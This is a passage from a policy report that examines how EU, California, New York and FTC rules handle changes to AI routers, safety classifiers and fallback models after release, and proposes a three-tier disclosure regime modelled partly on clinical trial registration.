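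The report has to describe each version of the model on the market and how their safeguards differ. It includes the system prompt, explains how the company ran and scored its evaluations, and compares the risks with safeguards on to the risks when evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. A complete explanation would include how the company scored fallback answers, but the Code doesn't specifically require that, or the share of runs in which another model answered.

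The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 20% of runs had a fallback, five randomly chosen runs would have a 67% chance of including at least one of them. At a 5% fallback rate, the chance is 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know that it needs them.

A separate documentation duty is better suited to routers and fallbacks. The company must keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, "explaining how software components build or feed into each other". This wording is from an annex to the Act, so the duty applies whether or not the company has signed the Code. The AI Office sees the description only on request.

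After release, the company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include new tools, more computation per answer, and a material change in how AI systems use the model. A new router could count as such a change. A weaker classifier could also require an update, because the safety case may depend on it.

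If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says the process is due before a "significant update". The company must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed.

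The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

### California and New York

California's law took effect in January 2026, and an Illinois law will follow in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended it in March 2026, bringing it closer to California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A comparison of the California text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows that the two laws' transparency provisions are now nearly identical.

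Both laws apply to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Larger developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They can put all this in a system card.

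Neither law requires the report to include the snapshot, the reasoning effort or the fallback rate. Scores on ordinary coding or science benchmarks don't have to appear unless the developer used them to assess catastrophic risk.

The laws also leave "substantially modified" undefined. Each larger developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. It must follow that framework, but a developer that counts only new weights as a substantial modification could change a router or classifier without publishing anything.

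Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could break the law in either state by citing a low cyber score as proof that its weights are harmless, knowing that a weaker fallback model gave most of the answers.

In New York, a larger developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Larger developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office and renew it after any material change. The law requires the statement to list owners, addresses and contacts, so a new fallback wouldn't require a renewal. But the office can add reporting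 requirements through regulations, so New York could require fallback information without a new law.

Companies that only host or build on other developers' models aren't frontier developers under the New York law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Independent routers and relays would therefore usually fall outside it, even if they secretly substituted one model for another.

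### Misleading claims to customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, on a point that could affect their decision. Leaving out important information can be deceptive too. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

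This duty applies to the claim, so it can cover ordinary benchmark scores, small companies and relays. In April 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text. According to the FTC, the underlying model was trained only for academic writing.

A company could mislead customers about a fallback in a similar way. In the invented benchmark of 100 tasks, the product scored 82% counting fallback answers and 72% without them. Advertising the 82% to API customers who get no fallback unless they opt in could be deceptive. A clear note beside the score would probably prevent that. But consumer law doesn't require the company to file its test configuration with anyone, and the FTC usually acts only after a claim has reached customers.

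### Changing the fallback model after filing

Suppose a developer releases Model A on March 1 and files its report that day. Flagged biology requests go to Model B, an older model. On April 1, the developer starts sending them to Model C, which is much better at biology. Model A's weights and classifier stay the same.

Under the EU Code, how soon the AI Office hears about the switch depends on the developer's original safety argument. If the developer argued that Model A was safe partly because Model B's knowledge of biology was too limited to make it dangerous, the switch undermines that argument. The developer would then have to reassess the risks before April 1 and give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it. If the argument never depended on Model B's limits, the AI Office might not hear about the switch until the six-monthly update on September 1,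 or later if an exception applied.

The developer could reply that it had already assessed Model C separately. The Code allows one report to cover several models when their risks can't be understood separately, but doesn't require it. It also doesn't specify whether a fallback model is part of the model it replaces. Separate assessments could miss what happens when Model C continues Model A's unfinished work.

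California and New York would probably require nothing on April 1, unless the developer's framework treated the switch as a substantial modification. If Model C were itself a frontier model, it would have needed its own transparency report, but that report wouldn't have to mention Model C's new role. If the framework named Model B as a safeguard, replacing it might require a material change to the framework, which the developer would have to publish and justify within 30 days.

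The developer could also leave up the old report, which still names Model B. Both state laws forbid making a misleading statement, but neither specifies whether that includes leaving up a statement that was true when published.

Consumer law would matter only if switching to a fallback model made the developer's advertising misleading. A better fallback might raise the product's score, which would give customers little reason to complain. But a developer that switched to a much worse model and kept advertising the old score could be liable.

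| Rule | What the duty attaches to | New router, classifier or fallback model | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The model, including its versions | Update if the change materially undermines the safety case | A summary, where necessary |
| California and New York | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Depends mostly on the developer's own framework | The transparency report, with permitted redactions |
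| FTC Act | A claim about a product | No filing, but the claim must not mislead | The claim, and any FTC action |

### A proposed rule with three tiers

A better rule would require developers to report changes to both the model and the deployed product. The proposal below divides this information by who needs it.

| Who sees it | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The models that can answer in the named model's place, the fallback share and scoring rule for each published score, and a dated log of changes |
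| The regulator | Fallback and refusal rates by topic, the routing rules in general terms, and evidence that the product is still safe enough after a change |
| Accredited evaluators | Logs of individual runs, a version with safeguards off, and a way to test each fallback model on its own and after a handover |

The public tier would be a short, compulsory version of the disclosure list for voluntary reports. The evaluators would check the developer's figures and report their findings to the regulator, and the developer would publish whether the figures passed.

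The EU Code already requires companies to use independent outside evaluators in most cases and to give them access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It also requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and good information security, which could form the basis for accreditation. California and New York would need to add more. The California Legislature removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's final law has no such requirement either, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

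Three kinds of change would count as material:

- A different model can now answer in the named model's place.
- A change to a router, classifier, system prompt or default reasoning effort could move a published score by five percentage points or more.
- A change weakens the evidence that the product is safe enough for its stated use.

The developer would record any of these changes in the public log on the day it took effect and notify the regulator within five business days. For the third kind, it would also have to send the regulator new evidence before making the change, but an urgent fix that only tightened a safeguard could go live before the evidence was sent. The developer would always compare the product with the last version it had reported, so that successive small changes would be counted together.

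The five-point threshold is a judgement, and a regulator might reasonably choose another. It is easy to apply to fallbacks, because replacing a fallback model can't move a score by more than the share of runs it took part in. Replacing a model that helped with 2% of runs can change the score by at most two points, so the developer would have to log the replacement and notify the regulator but wouldn't need to rerun the benchmark. Replacing fallbacks that helped with 74% of runs, as they did on SRE Bench, would require a new test.

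For other changes, chance could trigger the rule. If a product passes 68.7% of independent runs, two tests of 300 runs will differ by at least five points almost a fifth of the time, even if the product hasn't changed. With 1,000 runs each, this happens less than 2% of the time. Regulators should therefore set a minimum number of runs, or have developers compare the two versions on the same tasks.

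Under this rule, the developer of Model A would add a line to its log on April 1: "Flagged biology requests now go to Model C. Scores published before today used Model B." It would rerun any benchmark where Model B was used in at least 5% of runs. Because Model C is much better at biology, the developer would also need to show the regulator before the switch that flagged users couldn't get dangerous help from Model C.

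### Compliance with trial registration

The United States has had a similar system for medical research since 2007. Researchers must register many trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and must generally submit results within a year of the primary completion date. The duty covers unfavourable results and products that never reach the market, as Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains.

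Many researchers haven't complied. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Researchers had submitted results on time for 40.9% of them, and eventually for 63.8%. FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rule still had no results on the site, so about 70% had some. That suggests an improvement since 2020, but the two studies may have selected trials differently, and the FDA figure doesn't show how many results arrived late.

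Weak enforcement probably contributed. The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, but it had fined nobody by the time of the 2020 study. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. Some recipients may have done nothing wrong. Citeline's *The FDA and Trial Results* reports that the reminders seem to have included trials with valid permission to delay reporting or with results still under quality review.

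Medical journals got quicker results by requiring registration. In 2005, leading journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, and registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73% between May and October. Researchers who wanted to publish had an immediate reason to comply. Leaderboards could apply similar pressure by refusing scores that don't include the share of requests handled by a fallback model.

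Researchers register trials before the trials finish, so anyone can calculate how many results are missing. AI evaluations and product changes have no equivalent list, so a missing update is hard to notice. The public log would help only if outsiders could check it. For Anthropic's models, a simple script could check the log every day against the API's list of permitted fallbacks. Classifier changes would be harder to spot, and the accredited evaluators would have to look for them.

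The one-year medical deadline would also be far too slow for products like Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic changed repeatedly within two months.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

The public tier leaves out thresholds and rates by topic because security teams can reasonably worry that details about classifiers would help attackers. It names the fallback models, but users can often see those already because Anthropic's apps notify them when a switch happens. Attackers would still learn from a log entry when a biology classifier had been loosened, and so when to try again, so the regulator should be able to delay that detail. Both state laws already let developers redact information to protect public safety if they describe and justify the redaction where possible and keep the original for five years.

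The regulator's copy would also need protection from public disclosure. New York's public records law exempts reports of safety incidents and assessments of risks from internal use, but not fallback filings, so the state might have to add them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If the platform could also handle fallback filings, developers might not have to send the same information to each state.

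Companies may also argue that routing is a trade secret. The argument is fairly strong for the formula that decides when a cheaper model is good enough, and for each model's share of all customer traffic, which could reveal a company's costs. It is much weaker for each model's share of the runs on a published benchmark, because a company that uses a score to attract customers should have to disclose which models produced it. The proposal would make only the benchmark share public and would give the regulator only a general description of the routing rules.

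The cost to small developers is a more serious problem. California raised the revenue threshold for its extra duties from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in the legislature. The EU Code lets smaller companies provide less detail. Its drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but they warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

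DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that organisations running many clinical trials were much more likely to report on time than those running few, which suggests that an organisation's size affects its compliance. Small AI developers should therefore have to meet only the public tier, which a harness can largely fill in from its logs. Exempting them from that tier too would leave buyers unable to tell which model produced a small company's score.

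Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. The EU published its Code in July 2025, less than a year before Fable 5 made fallbacks a common problem for evaluators, and the drafters suggested reviewing it regularly, such as every two years. A rule that required developers to report "safety fallbacks" might miss whatever replaces them. A safer rule would require developers to report every model that contributed to an answer, whatever the mechanism. Developers could then redesign their routers freely, and a regulator with powers like New York's could adjust the thresholds without waiting for a new law.
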